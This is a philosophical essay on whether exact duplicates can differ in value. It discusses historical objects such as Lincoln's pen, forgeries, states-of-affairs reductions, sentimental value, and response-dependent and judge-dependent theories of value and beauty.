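Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen include original works of art among their examples. They say an original may have value for its own sake partly because of its causal relation to the artist. An admirer of El Greco can therefore concede to a formalist that the forger's canvas is exactly as beautiful as El Greco's and still maintain that El Greco's is the more valuable object. She doesn't have to show that any aesthetic property depends on history, which was the hardest part of Walton's and Levinson's case.

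How much these examples prove depends on whether the objects really are valuable for their own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen leave that open. They ask what kind of value a thing would have if it were reasonable to value it for its own sake because of its rarity or origin. Michael Zimmerman, who defends Moore's position, argues that a stamp has many relational properties that make it valuable, such as helping people to communicate, without making it valuable for its own sake, and asks why rarity should be different. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry, but answer that one can equally ask why some internal properties make a thing valuable for its own sake and others do not. The reply is fair as far as it goes, but the pen example still depends on the reader agreeing that the pen's past makes it valuable for its own sake, and not just interesting.

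### States of affairs as the bearers of value

Most defenders of Moore don't deny that the pen matters. They deny that the *pen* is what has the value. If p is Lincoln's pen and q is its duplicate, and V is value for its own sake, Kagan's example seems to show that:

p ≈I q, but V(p) > V(q)

This contradicts Moore's claim that exactly similar things have equal value. A defender of that claim can reply that the value belongs to a *state of affairs*, a way things are, such as there being a pen with which Lincoln signed the Proclamation. Lincoln and the signing are external to the pen but part of that state, so the state's value can depend entirely on what the state is like in itself. Lincoln signed nothing with the duplicate, so it has no matching state, and the example no longer contains two exactly similar things with different values.

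Many philosophers have held that only states or facts have value in the most basic sense. Perrine, in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman’s The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, takes a moderate form of this view, allowing that particular objects may have final value, but only because of the value of states of affairs about them. The view is attractive in practice because logicians have a developed theory of sentences such as "it is good that it rained", and because the values in a situation are easier to add up if they all belong to the same sort of thing. Another argument is that to be good is to be worth preferring or promoting, and we prefer and promote states of affairs. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange, for example, really prefers eating the apple, or having it.

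Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that the reduction gets the order of explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, this is because the wilderness is valuable, so the state of affairs gets its value from the thing. In some cases the state of affairs may have no value at all. They cite Kant's view that judging a thing beautiful does not commit anyone to thinking its existence good. An admirer may think Diana's dress valuable, and think that nobody should destroy it, without believing that the world is better for containing it.

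They also doubt that anyone can say which state is the valuable one. It might be good that the dress exists, or that it goes on existing now that it does. Perhaps its survival is not good but its destruction would be bad, or would be bad only if it were deliberate. Ingmar Persson suggested a different state, the dress's having belonged to Diana. This avoids the cart-before-the-horse objection, because the state does not consist in the existence of a valuable thing. But they find it strange to think it valuable that the dress belonged to her. Persson's proposal faces a further difficulty, because it would still be true that Diana had owned the dress if somebody burned it tomorrow. A curator who locks the dress in a fireproof case therefore does nothing to preserve that state.

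Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's main reply is to the argument from preference. They accept that a valuable thing is one that calls for a certain response, but deny that preferring and promoting are the only responses that count. Franz Brentano and his followers had explained value in terms of love, admiration and respect, which people direct at persons and things as well as at states of affairs. We can also cherish, protect or care for a thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen follow Marcia Baron in thinking that some values may call for producing more of the valuable thing and others for honouring it. A wilderness calls for protection, and Diana's dress calls for being cherished and preserved. Rabinowicz had pointed out elsewhere that someone who thinks Bartók's fourth quartet is better than his third need not prefer that the fourth exist, or that anyone play it.

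Zimmerman replied that one could treasure the dress for the sake of the fact about Diana, even if treasuring is not the right attitude to the fact itself. An object might derive its value from a state without having the same kind of value as that state. This is possible, but it gives up the simplicity that made the reduction attractive, since there would again be two kinds of value and we would have to explain how one produces the other.

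The reply from fitting responses is the strongest of these, because it removes the reason for thinking that a reduction must be available. It doesn't show that the reduction is false, and Kagan seems to have thought that it might succeed. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that a successful reduction would leave little point in arguing for their conclusion, but the dispute matters less to the comparison of duplicates than this suggests. Even if the value belongs to states, a curator who can save only one of the two pens from a fire still has a reason to save Lincoln's, and examining the pens would not reveal that reason. The reduction preserves Moore's principle by counting the pen's history as part of the thing evaluated. Zangwill noticed the same move in aesthetics, where a work's origin might be intrinsic to the work but not to the canvas. In both cases, the answer to the question about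 two matching physical objects stays the same.

### Tucker's objection

Tucker attacks the examples from another direction. He calls philosophers who separate final from intrinsic value *conditionalists*, and argues that the pen, the dress and the coat have no final value by the conditionalists' own definitions of it. His argument about the pen runs as follows:

1. If the pen has final value, this is because it had instrumental value. Kagan says as much, since he thinks that without its role in the signing the pen would probably have no final value at all.
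2. If the pen had instrumental value, this is because something else has value, namely what the signing brought about.
3. So if the pen has final value, this is because something else has value.

The third claim follows from the transitivity of "because". It conflicts with each of the three accounts of final value that Tucker finds in the literature. On the first, a thing has final value only if its value does not derive from the value of anything else. On the second, it must be fitting to care about the thing itself, and Tucker takes this to exclude caring about it because something else is worth caring about. On the last, the thing must contribute to the value of the world directly, not through something else's contribution.

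He anticipates the reply that the pen's value depends only partly on other valuable things. He says this standard is too broad, because it would count even a knife's instrumental value as final value. That value depends partly on the value of what people cut with the knife and partly on the shape of the blade.

The argument is strongest against the pen, because Kagan supplied the premise about its usefulness. But one can still dispute the definition of caring about something for its own sake. We admire Lincoln for freeing slaves, and we would not admire him for it if their freedom had been worthless. Tucker's test then seems to imply that we do not admire Lincoln for his own sake, even though he is the person we admire. Tucker could answer that we really admire Lincoln's courage and judgement, which belong to Lincoln, and he does allow that a whole may have final value because of its parts.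 But the example suggests that "because" can introduce either the reason for an attitude or the object that the attitude is ultimately about. The freeing of the slaves may be our reason for treasuring the pen without being what we treasure.

The coat raises a different difficulty, because Korsgaard made its usefulness a *condition* of its final value, and a condition need not be what makes a thing good. A match needs oxygen to light, but we usually say it lit because somebody struck it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report that Jonathan Dancy draws this distinction for value, between features that make a thing valuable and features that only enable others to do so. On this view, the coat's softness and cut could make it valuable, provided that it also keeps somebody warm. Its value would not derive from the value of warmth, but it would not supervene on the coat alone either, because a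 duplicate in a world without cold would lack it. Tucker rules this out by counting anything that even partly explains a thing's value as something the thing is valuable because of. His definition also denies final value to the happiness of a good person, since Kant explained its goodness partly by the goodness of the will that goes with it. That happiness is the conditionalists' central case, so they could reasonably reject the definition.

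Tucker needs an extra step for the dress, since nobody claimed that its value comes from its usefulness. He argues that its value must depend on the value of Diana's life and actions, because the dress would be worth something different if she had been a villain. This is plausible for people who idolise her, but it does not apply to every example of this kind. Museums keep the belongings of tyrants. A gun from Verdun is interesting because the battle was terrible and important, whether or not anyone thinks it was good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that such objects get their value from the *importance* of something else. If importance is not itself a kind of value, the second step of Tucker's argument fails for the gun, and perhaps for Napoleon's hat.

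Tucker concedes that his argument may not apply to O'Neill's wilderness, because the absence of human beings is not obviously a valuable thing from which the forest could derive its value. He is confident that defenders of Moore can deal with the example in some other way, but he does not try to. The concession matters because the example concerns the forest's history. If a company cleared a forest and replanted it tree for tree, the new forest might match the old one exactly and still lack the value that some people find in the original.

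### Sentimental value

Tucker thinks the conditionalists noticed a real kind of value but misnamed it. They assumed that anything we value as more than a means must have value as an end, but there are other possibilities. Langton had made a similar point with the case of Rudolph, who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He doesn't value it for its effects, and so not as a means, but he doesn't value it for its own sake either. She also describes a painting as having extrinsic but not instrumental value as the work of Picasso.

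Tucker argues that the pen, the dress and the coat have *sentimental value*, roughly a capacity to arouse our sentiments. This is value for particular people, whereas final value is supposed to be impartial. He adds that the conditionalists slide from the claim that people value a thing to the claim that it is valuable, which leads to contradiction when some people love a thing and others hate it. The charge is only partly fair. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen criticise Korsgaard for blurring this distinction and say that their own subject is what is valuable, although they do rely on what admirers feel when they discuss the dress.

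The diagnosis fits the dress well, since someone with no interest in Diana doesn't seem to be missing anything about it. It fits the pen less well. Tucker says the pen's value looks impartial because Lincoln moves so many people. But a museum might mislabel its pens, so that visitors are moved by a duplicate they believe Lincoln used to sign the Proclamation, while his actual pen lies in a drawer. If sentimental value is just a capacity to arouse sentiment, the duplicate has at least as much of it as the original until the labels are corrected. Yet on learning the truth, the visitors would surely say that they had been moved by the wrong pen. Their feelings are about an object with a certain past, and can be directed at the wrong object. Tucker can amend his account to require a real connection with Lincoln, but then the pen's value depends on its history and not only on its effect on people.

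Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, objects to the kind of definition Tucker relies on. People value family heirlooms on condition that they once belonged to a certain relative, and because that relative matters to them. If valuing a thing for its own sake must be unconditional and underived, nobody can value an heirloom for its own sake, which settles the question by definition. Tenen wants a test that both sides can use. He suggests that we value a thing for the sake of something else when we take ourselves to have certain reasons concerning it because of a desire that it contribute to that other thing. He finds that more obvious tests, such as whether the thing is irreplaceable, fail. For example, Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. No other ring would do, even though she cares about it only because it gives her partner joy.

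By Tenen's test, a curator who wants the pen to attract visitors values it partly for the sake of something else. If she would still guard it without that desire, she may also value it for its own sake, even though her reason involves Lincoln. The test concerns how people value things, so it can't show that the pen deserves her care, but it does show that Tucker's conclusion follows from a definition his opponents need not accept.

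### Whether final value must rest on essential properties

Even if a thing's history can help make it valuable for its own sake, some parts of that history may not count. One proposal is that final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, must rest on *essential* properties, those the thing could not have lacked. The motive is a doubt that valuing a thing for its contingent properties is valuing the thing itself. Jonas Olson argued that if we value a person because of her courage, we are really valuing the courage, since she could easily have been a coward. Similarly, a collector who admires a butterfly for its beauty, and suffocates it to keep it, does not seem to value the butterfly for its own sake.

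Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's internal properties, from essential value, which a thing has in every possible world where it exists. A ship's colour is internal to it, but its owners could have painted it differently, so value that depends on its colour is intrinsic but not essential. The two philosophers ask what is so special about depending on internal properties if these can be as accidental as relations. They think essential value might deserve more attention from philosophers than intrinsic value does, though they doubt that much of what we care about has it.

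Essential properties can also be relational. A banknote is arguably a banknote only because of its connection to a bank, and a lump of metal that happened to form in the shape of a hammer on an empty planet would arguably not be a hammer. The best-known candidate for an essential relational property is an object's origin. Saul Kripke argued that a particular wooden table could not have been made from a different block of wood, even if a carpenter could have made a table exactly like it from another block. If something similar holds for works of art, only El Greco could have painted *View of Toledo*, though another painter could have bought the same canvas.

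The value of Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress rests on what happened to them after they were made, which is not essential to them. Lincoln might have signed the Proclamation with a different pen, and Diana might have given the dress away without wearing it. So if final value must rest on essential properties, and origin is one, an original painting can have final value because of its past, but the pen and the dress, the two most famous examples, cannot.

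Any property is essential to a thing under a description that mentions the property. So if a defender of the pen says its use is essential to it *as* the pen that signed the Proclamation, the principle excludes hardly anything. Generous bases made aesthetic supervenience trivial in a similar way. The strict version, which counts only properties a thing could not have lacked, excludes too much. A vase could have had a different glaze, and a kind person could have grown up cruel, so on this version nobody could value the vase for its own sake because of its colour, or the person because of her kindness. Even if kindness is part of her deep character, she could have lacked it. The butterfly collector goes wrong in what he is willing to do to the butterfly, which explains the case better than the status of its beauty does.

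Even if one accepts the strict principle, it does not restore the view that value depends on the object alone. Suppose that El Greco's canvas has final value because he painted it, and that being painted by him is essential to it. The painting then keeps that part of its value in every world where it exists, as Moore required of a single thing. The forger's copy is exactly like the painting, but being made by the forger is essential to the copy. It therefore never has that value, and Moore's claim about exact likeness fails.

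## Value as a disposition to move evaluators, 1985 to 2012

An object's worth might also depend on the people who judge it. Hume had argued that beauty depends on the responses of good critics, and in the 1980s several philosophers revived this idea and applied it to values in general, using colour as their model. An apple in a closed cupboard is red because it would look red to people with normal sight in good light. Similarly, a kind act or a fine painting may be valuable because of how it would affect us.

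*Values and Secondary Qualities* (McDowell, 1985) compares values to colours in answer to J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that there are no objective goods. Mackie thought that an objective good would have to attract anyone who knew about it, whatever that person was like, and that such a thing would be too queer to exist. McDowell agreed that when we value something we seem to be noticing a feature of the world, but he thought Mackie had modelled values on *primary qualities* such as shape, which things have whatever our senses are like. He thought *secondary qualities* such as colour were a better model. These are essentially connected with how things appear to creatures like us, yet a thing can have them when nobody is looking. In McDowell's words, values, like colours, are "not there independently of our sensibility".

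McDowell saw an important difference between colours and values. A red thing merely causes us to see red, while a valuable thing *merits* the attitude we take to it. Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* raises another difficulty. A coat of green paint changes how a red object looks, and the object is then no longer red. If values were secondary qualities, somebody could in principle change a thing's value in the same way, by changing how judges respond to it. Yet a propagandist who gets everyone to approve of a cruel act has only hidden its cruelty. A defender of the comparison can say that only the responses of undeceived judges count. That restriction is sensible, but it requires an account of deception that the theory of colour never needed, since nobody thinks that paint deceives us about the colour of a door.

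### The formula and what goes into it

The theories that followed share a general formula:

x has value V if and only if x is disposed to produce response R in evaluators E under conditions C.

According to Yates's *Response-Dependence* (2008), Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts tied in this way to our responses. The formula must restrict who counts as an evaluator, because otherwise it fits any property. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995), Vallentyne imagines beings who see all and only square things as square. A thing is square if and only if it would look square to them, but this doesn't show that squareness depends on being seen. A useful account must therefore describe the evaluators without stipulating that they get the answer right.

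David Lewis specified the formula most fully. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. His response R is *desiring to desire*, rather than desire itself. In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) explains why with his own example of a smoker who loves cigarettes but wants to be rid of the desire for them. The smoker desires to smoke but does not value smoking. By contrast, someone torn between seeing a film and finishing a paper doesn't want to lose either desire.

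On López de Sa's reading, the evaluators E are "we", meaning everyone disposed to value the matter in question exactly as the speaker is. The conditions C are that these people are as fully acquainted with the thing in imagination as they can be. Lewis did not require them to know every relevant fact, though some critics thought he should have. The choice matters for forgery, because a viewer can imagine every inch of two matching canvases without knowing who painted either.

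| Account | Response R | Evaluators E | Conditions C |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell | An attitude or state of will that the thing merits | People with our sensibility | Awareness of the thing |
| Lewis | Desiring to desire it | Those disposed to value as the speaker does | Fullest possible imaginative acquaintance |
| Johnston's general scheme | Any response directed at the thing | Any subjects, if the description is substantial | Any conditions, if the description is substantial |
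| Vallentyne's simple account of wrongness | Disapproval | Any being of a specified sort | Considering the act in specified circumstances |

Johnston's scheme describes a family of theories, so it leaves its blanks unfilled. Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium as Lewis and Johnston, defended a dispositional theory of moral rightness. He thought a theory of rightness would draw on a theory of value, so he did not see his theory as a rival to Lewis's.

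Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). It is subjectivism because it explains value in terms of our attitudes. The bells and whistles allow for error, since a person who has never properly imagined a thing may be wrong about whether he would value it.

### The same painting under reversed tastes

The formula is still ambiguous when we apply it to an imagined situation. "Evaluators" could mean the people in that situation (the *flexible* reading) or people as they actually are (the *rigid* reading).

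Suppose that people here delight in stormy landscapes and are bored by calm ones, and that we score delight as +1 and boredom as −1. Now suppose that everybody had grown up with the opposite tastes, but El Greco's canvas was physically identical, had the same history and hung in the same gallery.

| Reading | The stormy *Toledo* in our situation | The same canvas where tastes are reversed |
|---|---|---|
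| Flexible | +1 | −1 |
| Rigid, fixed on us | +1 | +1 |

On the flexible reading, the painting is beautiful here and ugly there, although neither the painting nor its past has changed. On the rigid reading, it is just as beautiful there, and the people who yawn at it are failing to respond to its beauty. But if those people also used "beautiful" rigidly, with themselves as the fixed evaluators, they would give the painting −1 in both situations. The rigid reading keeps the painting's value constant, but it doesn't give the two groups a shared standard.

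The two readings give the same results for our own situation, so no survey of what people like could decide between them. López de Sa proposes asking how we would describe the imagined situation. We use "beautiful" rigidly if we would say that the painting is still beautiful there, and flexibly if we would say that it is not.

Answers seem to vary with the value in question. Simon Blackburn pointed out that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it would not become permissible, and people would have become worse. The rigid reading gives this result. Peter Railton argued the other side with a case that Yates summarises. In it, future people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed, a clone of Ethan who doesn't know it, shares a taxi with Ethan and a stranger called Bill, and would get more out of talking to Bill. If we fix our present feelings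 for kinship as the standard, it may be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, and we have to say that future people have grown insensitive to the value of kin.

Railton's case is weaker than Blackburn's. Our actual attitudes include a wish that other people should get what fulfils *them*, so someone who takes those attitudes as the fixed standard of value can still say that Ed does better to talk to Bill. The future people's tastes then matter because they affect those people's welfare, and need not set the standard. The same reasoning does not make cruelty acceptable when people come to enjoy it, because the animals suffer as much as before.

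### Moore's test and changed laws

Moore's test requires an exact duplicate to have the same value in any universe, even one with different causal laws. To see which readings pass, let r(x; E, C, L) be the response that a thing with x's intrinsic nature would produce in evaluators E under conditions C and laws of nature L. Write @ for the actual situation and w for any other. The value of x in w could then be any of these:

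Flexible: V(x, w) = r(x; E(w), C(w), L(w))

Evaluators and conditions fixed: V(x, w) = r(x; E(@), C(@), L(w))

Laws fixed too: V(x, w) = r(x; E(@), C(@), L(@))

The flexible reading fails the test, as the reversed tastes showed. The rigid reading also fails if it holds only the evaluators and conditions fixed, because of Moore's point about causal laws. Under different laws of light, the pigment of El Greco's livid sky over Toledo might reflect a soft pink. People exactly like us would then see a rosy evening and might feel nothing of what we feel. Under stranger laws, people with our bodies might not live long enough to see the painting.

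This argument does not defeat the version of the dispositional account that fixes the laws of nature as well as people's responses. On that version, the value of a canvas in a distant universe depends on how a canvas with the same intrinsic nature would affect us here, under our own laws. Only the object's intrinsic nature can vary, so exact duplicates must have equal value. Vallentyne's definition of a rigid account fixes both people's responses and the laws that govern those responses. To meet Moore's test, an account must also fix the laws that govern how light or sound travels from the object to the person.

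If C includes knowing who painted a canvas, people may respond differently to two duplicates even under fixed laws. The formula above rules this out by making the response depend only on the object's intrinsic nature. A rigid theory therefore agrees with Moore only if it also excludes the object's history from C.

Moore had concluded that value is not intrinsic if it consists in people's feelings. The fully rigid theory looks like a counterexample, because it defines value by feelings and still passes his test. Moore could answer that the theory is subjective only on the surface, and that the property it describes has nothing to do with feelings. Vallentyne argues for this conclusion.

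### Vallentyne's argument

Suppose that an act is wrong if and only if certain people, in certain conditions, would disapprove of it. Vallentyne asks what wrongness is if we fix the people, the conditions and the laws once and for all. His argument runs as follows:

1. The fixed people respond to features of acts and don't disapprove at random. Perhaps they disapprove of exactly those acts that fail to maximise happiness.
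2. If several different features provoke their disapproval, there is still a single attribute that all and only the provoking acts have, namely having at least one of those features.
3. Because the people, conditions and laws never vary, an act in any possible situation is wrong if and only if it has this attribute.
4. Attributes that necessarily belong to the same things are identical.
5. So wrongness *is* the attribute that provokes the disapproval, such as failing to maximise happiness.

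The attribute of failing to maximise happiness does not involve anyone's disapproval. Disapproval serves only to pick out that attribute, much as "the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers" picks out H₂O. Water would still be H₂O if people drank something else. Vallentyne concludes that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism, and that wrongness truly depends on responses only if the relevant responses vary with the situation of the act.

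A simple response-dependent account says that an act is wrong if the agent's own society would disapprove of it. Torture for fun would then be permissible in a society that approves of it. Vallentyne finds this crazy as a judgement on the act, though not clearly wrong as a judgement from the agent's own point of view. A less extreme version counts only how the society's members would respond if they were better informed and more benevolent. This version is still truly response-dependent as long as their actual dispositions make some difference.

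The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the fourth step. Every plane figure with three sides has three angles, and vice versa, yet many philosophers think that having three sides and having three angles are different properties. Vallentyne grants that there are finer ways to count attributes but says he is using the coarser one, and on that one he is right. The people's disapproval may still *explain* why the provoking features make an act wrong, and an argument about which attributes go together in every situation can't rule that out.

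### What value depends on and what makes it value

Suppose a fairground ride admits any child taller than the owner's daughter. If the attendant measures each child against the daughter as she is that day, he may admit a boy in May and refuse him in August because she has outgrown him. If the attendant instead uses a mark the owner made on a post at her height on opening day, admission depends only on the child's own height, although the daughter's height determined where the mark is.

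A subjectivist can treat attitudes in either way. Under the flexible reading, our attitudes belong to the base on which value supervenes, since a change in them can change a painting's value while the painting stays the same. Under the fully rigid reading the base may contain only the object's features, while the attitudes settle which features count. They then *constitute* the value without being part of its base, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen thought our desires might. If n(x) is the object's intrinsic nature, the difference is one of form:

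Attitudes in the base: V(x, w) = g(n(x), attitudes in w)

Attitudes as constitutive: V(x, w) = f(n(x)), where our actual attitudes determine f

A subjectivist of the second kind can accept the object-only view. He and Moore may agree about the value of every duplicate in every possible universe but disagree about why duplicates are equal in value. The object-only view therefore differs from the view that value is independent of minds, and showing that exact duplicates must be equally good would not refute subjectivism.

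The dispute between the two is at least as old as Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Either way, an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Yates uses the example to explain Crispin Wright's distinction between two kinds of judgement. Normal people's judgements about squareness only reflect which things are square, while their judgements about redness may help to determine which things are red. An "if and only if" statement is compatible with either relation between the judgements and the facts.

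Vallentyne's argument suggests that attitudes, once fixed, only attach the word "wrong" to a property that was there anyway. This seems too quick when the features that move us are a mixed collection. People may delight in a livid sky, the balance of two towers and the restraint of a grey wall, which may have nothing in common except that they delight us. The list of such features would still determine which paintings are beautiful, but the only explanation for why those features and not others are on it may be that people respond to them. If a single feature underlies our responses, however, objectivists can reasonably say that this feature was the value all along.

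Even a subjectivist who uses a fixed standard has to admit that the standard could have been different. If people had always had the opposite tastes, their word "beautiful" would have referred to calm landscapes. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, "but it comes too close for comfort".

### The case for flexible values

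López de Sa is more comfortable with that result than Lewis was. He defines *realism* about a property as the claim that it is not flexible, so colours can count as real even if they are dispositions, provided the relevant observers are fixed. He then argues that values are flexible and therefore not real in this sense.

His first example is being funny. *The Simpsons* is funny, but suppose our sense of humour had been so different that the programme never amused anyone. He thinks most people would not insist that it would still have been funny and that its viewers would have missed the joke. He says the same of being tasty, comfortable or fashionable. He allows that people can be mistaken about such things, since a funny joke can fail to amuse them on a bad day.

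To extend the claim to goodness in general, López de Sa adapts Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that his friend Santi tells him a lie, and that López de Sa is disposed on reflection to value the lie. In another situation, otherwise as similar as possible, López de Sa is stricter about lying and would not value it. He judges that the lie would not be good in that situation. If he is right, "good" is flexible too.

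This is the weakest step. People who readily give up the funniness of *The Simpsons* may have no firm opinion about Santi's lie. If we replace the lie with torture for fun, most will agree with Vallentyne that this stays wrong however people feel. López de Sa knows that many readers report different intuitions. He doesn't claim to refute them, but offers two considerations that might lead them to reconsider.

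One argument concerns motivation. It seems part of the idea of goodness that if something is good, we would desire it after proper reflection, leaving aside weakness of will. López de Sa argues that only flexible value guarantees this. On the rigid reading, something may be good in a situation where the people would not want it, however carefully they reflected. In *Values vs. secondary qualities* (2006), he presses the point against the comparison of value with colour. He argues that on one interpretation McDowell vindicates realism but has no adequate reply to Mackie, and on the other he has a reply but puts realism at risk.

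A rigid theorist can answer that "we" in the principle about motivation also means us as we actually are, and that we *would* desire what is good, wherever it was. The flexible reading does not provide what Mackie described either, which was a good that would attract people however they were made. Flexible values always attract suitable people on reflection, but only because what counts as good changes with the people.

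The other consideration adapts Johnston's *missing explanation argument*, which he had aimed at response-dependent accounts of colour. We perceive a colour only if it helps explain why we are generally disposed to have certain experiences. But if being red consists, in every situation, in being disposed to give the people there experiences of red, it can't explain why they have that disposition. The explanation would be that things tend to look red to us because they tend to look red to us. So if colours do explain our general dispositions, they are not flexible.

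López de Sa accepts the argument but says we don't need values to explain our responses to things. Perhaps certain things amuse people in general because they lead us to expect a connection between ideas that we know to be unconnected. If so, it would add nothing to say that they also amuse us because they are funny. He thinks some complicated causal story likewise explains why we are disposed to value certain things, and that their being good is not part of it.

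People often seem to laugh because a joke is funny, but its being funny explains a particular laugh, not the general tendency to laugh. Similarly, a glass can break because it was fragile, but saying that it tends to break because it is fragile explains nothing. Nicholas Sturgeon raised a more serious challenge. He described someone who sees children setting fire to a cat and at once thinks that it is wrong, and asked whether she would have thought so even if it had not been wrong. Sturgeon said that to imagine the act not being wrong, we have to imagine the children doing something different, and then she might well have reacted differently. So the wrongness does seem relevant to her reaction. López de Sa replies that Sturgeon has assumed that an act can't differ in wrongness without differing in its natural features, which a believer in flexible values denies. If wrongness varies with the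 people who judge it, we can imagine the same act not being wrong by imagining different judges.

The reply works, but the missing explanation supports flexible values less than López de Sa hopes, because an objectivist may also hold that goodness causes nothing. López de Sa concedes part of this when he discusses Thomas Nagel's complaint that explanatory power is not the test of what is real in ethics. Beauty may also be a harder case than humour. Many people would say that Homer has pleased readers for so long because his poems are beautiful, and would take this to explain a general tendency.

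López de Sa also concludes that flexible values supervene on the natural world as a whole, because it includes people's psychology. They do not supervene on a thing's own features, or on anything else independent of the people who value it, and every case that shows a value to be flexible is a counterexample to such supervenience.

### Beauty, pleasure and Martians

In aesthetics, philosophers have long treated response-dependence as the default view, usually taking the relevant response to be pleasure. Watkins and Shelley (2012) oppose this view and trace its appeal to the thought that objects cannot bear aesthetic value by themselves. They stress that, on such theories, having aesthetic value *just is* being such as to bring about a certain response, and the response is not just a way to identify the property. Their criticism therefore applies to a stronger claim than the one Vallentyne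 attributes to rigid accounts.

Shelley had argued in 2010 that the goodness of pleasure doesn't fully explain why a beautiful thing is good or gives us reasons. King's *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory* collects this objection with several others. Some great art is painful and doesn't please even ideal audiences. People can sensibly say that a thing is beautiful but that they don't like it. Many normal people in normal conditions might be wrong about what is beautiful, whereas it would be astonishing if they were wrong about what is red.

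The first two of King's additions count more against choosing pleasure as the response than against the view that value depends on responses. A defender can let R be absorption or awe, which a tragedy might be disposed to produce. The possibility of widespread error is harder to accommodate. King thinks it favours *fittingness* theories, on which a thing is beautiful if pleasure would be a fitting response to it, whether or not people tend to feel any. McDowell's talk of merit fits this kind of theory, and so does Hume's account if good sense and freedom from prejudice are themselves evaluative notions. But fittingness theories give up much of what made the dispositional theory attractive, which was that Lewis could explain value in terms of psychology alone. Their defenders still have to explain what makes enjoyment fitting, and can't simply cite people's tendency to enjoy the thing. King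 adds that a work's insightfulness and its power to change a viewer's perspective are problems even for fittingness theories, and recommends restricting response-dependence to some aesthetic properties.

Watkins and Shelley also discuss Nick Zangwill's Martians, whose responses differ from ours. Suppose that Martians with excellent eyesight feel only disgust at the *View of Toledo* but are delighted by a grey slab that bores us. This example alone doesn't establish that beauty is a relation between a thing and an audience, and Watkins and Shelley, who oppose response-dependence, reject that conclusion. A reader with no Greek gets nothing from Homer in the original, but nobody infers that the poem's merit consists in its effect on those who know Greek. Perhaps the Martians, like this reader, lack something they need to appreciate the painting. But the Martians can also say that we lack something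 we need to appreciate the slab.

Someone who favours response-dependence has three ways to deal with the Martians:

- She can fix the evaluators as actual human beings. The *Toledo* is then beautiful whatever the Martians feel, but they can fix the standard on themselves with equal right.
- She can say that responses must be fitting, and that one group responds badly. But she then needs some account of what makes a response fit, and may find none that doesn't favour her own group.
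- She can relativise the value. The painting has the power to delight human beings and, at the same time, the power to disgust Martians, and there is no further question about which power is beauty.

The last reply is the best in this case, because it describes both the Martians and human beings without privileging either, and neither need have made a mistake. It also fits Simoniti's *Beauty and power*, which treats aesthetic properties as real powers of objects. Matthen's *Aesthetic Hedonism* defends a version of this reply for human cultures. Jazz lovers get less pleasure from the Bollywood singer Asha Bhosle than her admirers do, and her admirers get less from Ella Fitzgerald than jazz lovers do. Matthen thinks neither fact shows that one singer is better, although judges within a culture can rank Milton above Ogilby.

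Relativising the value also changes what the Martian example shows about duplicates. If being beautiful to humans and being beautiful to Martians are two different powers, the same canvas can have the first and lack the second, and so can every exact duplicate of it under the same laws. Two matching canvases would differ in beauty only if each were judged by a different audience's response.

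## Evaluators who differ and how they came to differ, 2000 to 2020

Two people from the same town can disagree about a painting as stubbornly as human beings and Martians. Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, gives an account on which both of them may be right. He begins with concepts whose correct use depends on who is using them. A lightbulb is a lightbulb whoever classifies it, but a man correctly applies the concept *one's own uncle* only to his own uncle. Concepts such as *beautiful*, *funny* and *disgusting* are similar, in his view, except that they depend on how the person responds. They follow a schema:

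It is correct for judge s to apply C to object o if and only if, under favourable conditions, s is disposed to respond to o with R.

For *funny* the response is amusement, and for *beautiful* it is a kind of aesthetic pleasure. Conditions are favourable if, for example, the light is good and the viewer is awake, sober and free from prejudice. Kölbel calls concepts that fit the schema *judge-dependent*. His evidence is that we suspect someone hasn't grasped the concept of funny if she calls things funny that never amuse her, even in favourable conditions.

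Judge-dependence alone doesn't imply that different people are right about different things. Kölbel thinks the concept of red also fits the schema but requires competent judges in good conditions to agree, at least roughly. He finds no such requirement in the concept of beauty.

### Two judges and one painting

Suppose Marta and Leo are looking at El Greco's *View of Toledo*, and both can see every brushstroke. Marta is disposed to delight in the picture, while Leo would remain unmoved however long he looked. By the schema, it is correct for Marta to call the painting beautiful and incorrect for Leo to do so. They are judging one canvas with one history, so the object and its production history, even taken together, don't determine whether the judgement is correct.

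Now hang the forger's perfect copy beside the original, and suppose that neither visitor knows which is which.

| Object and judge | Response under favourable conditions | Correct to call it beautiful? |
|---|---|---|
| El Greco's canvas, Marta | Delight | Yes |
| The copy, Marta | Delight | Yes |
| El Greco's canvas, Leo | None | No |
| The copy, Leo | None | No |

Kölbel says that correctness depends on the features of the object that cause responses and on the judge's *response profile*, meaning her dispositions to respond. If the laws of nature and the favourable conditions stay fixed, a difference in correctness requires a difference in one or the other. Covariation therefore returns once the base is the pair of object and judge:

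(o₁ ≈ o₂ and s₁ ≈ s₂) → (C is correct for s₁ to apply to o₁ ↔ C is correct for s₂ to apply to o₂)

Here two objects match if they share all their response-causing features, and two judges match if they share a response profile. The principle is substantive because it implies that anyone with Marta's profile is also right to call the painting beautiful. It goes further than the flexible reading of a dispositional theory, which lets value vary with the people in an imagined situation, because the correct verdict differs between Marta and Leo even though they are in the same situation.

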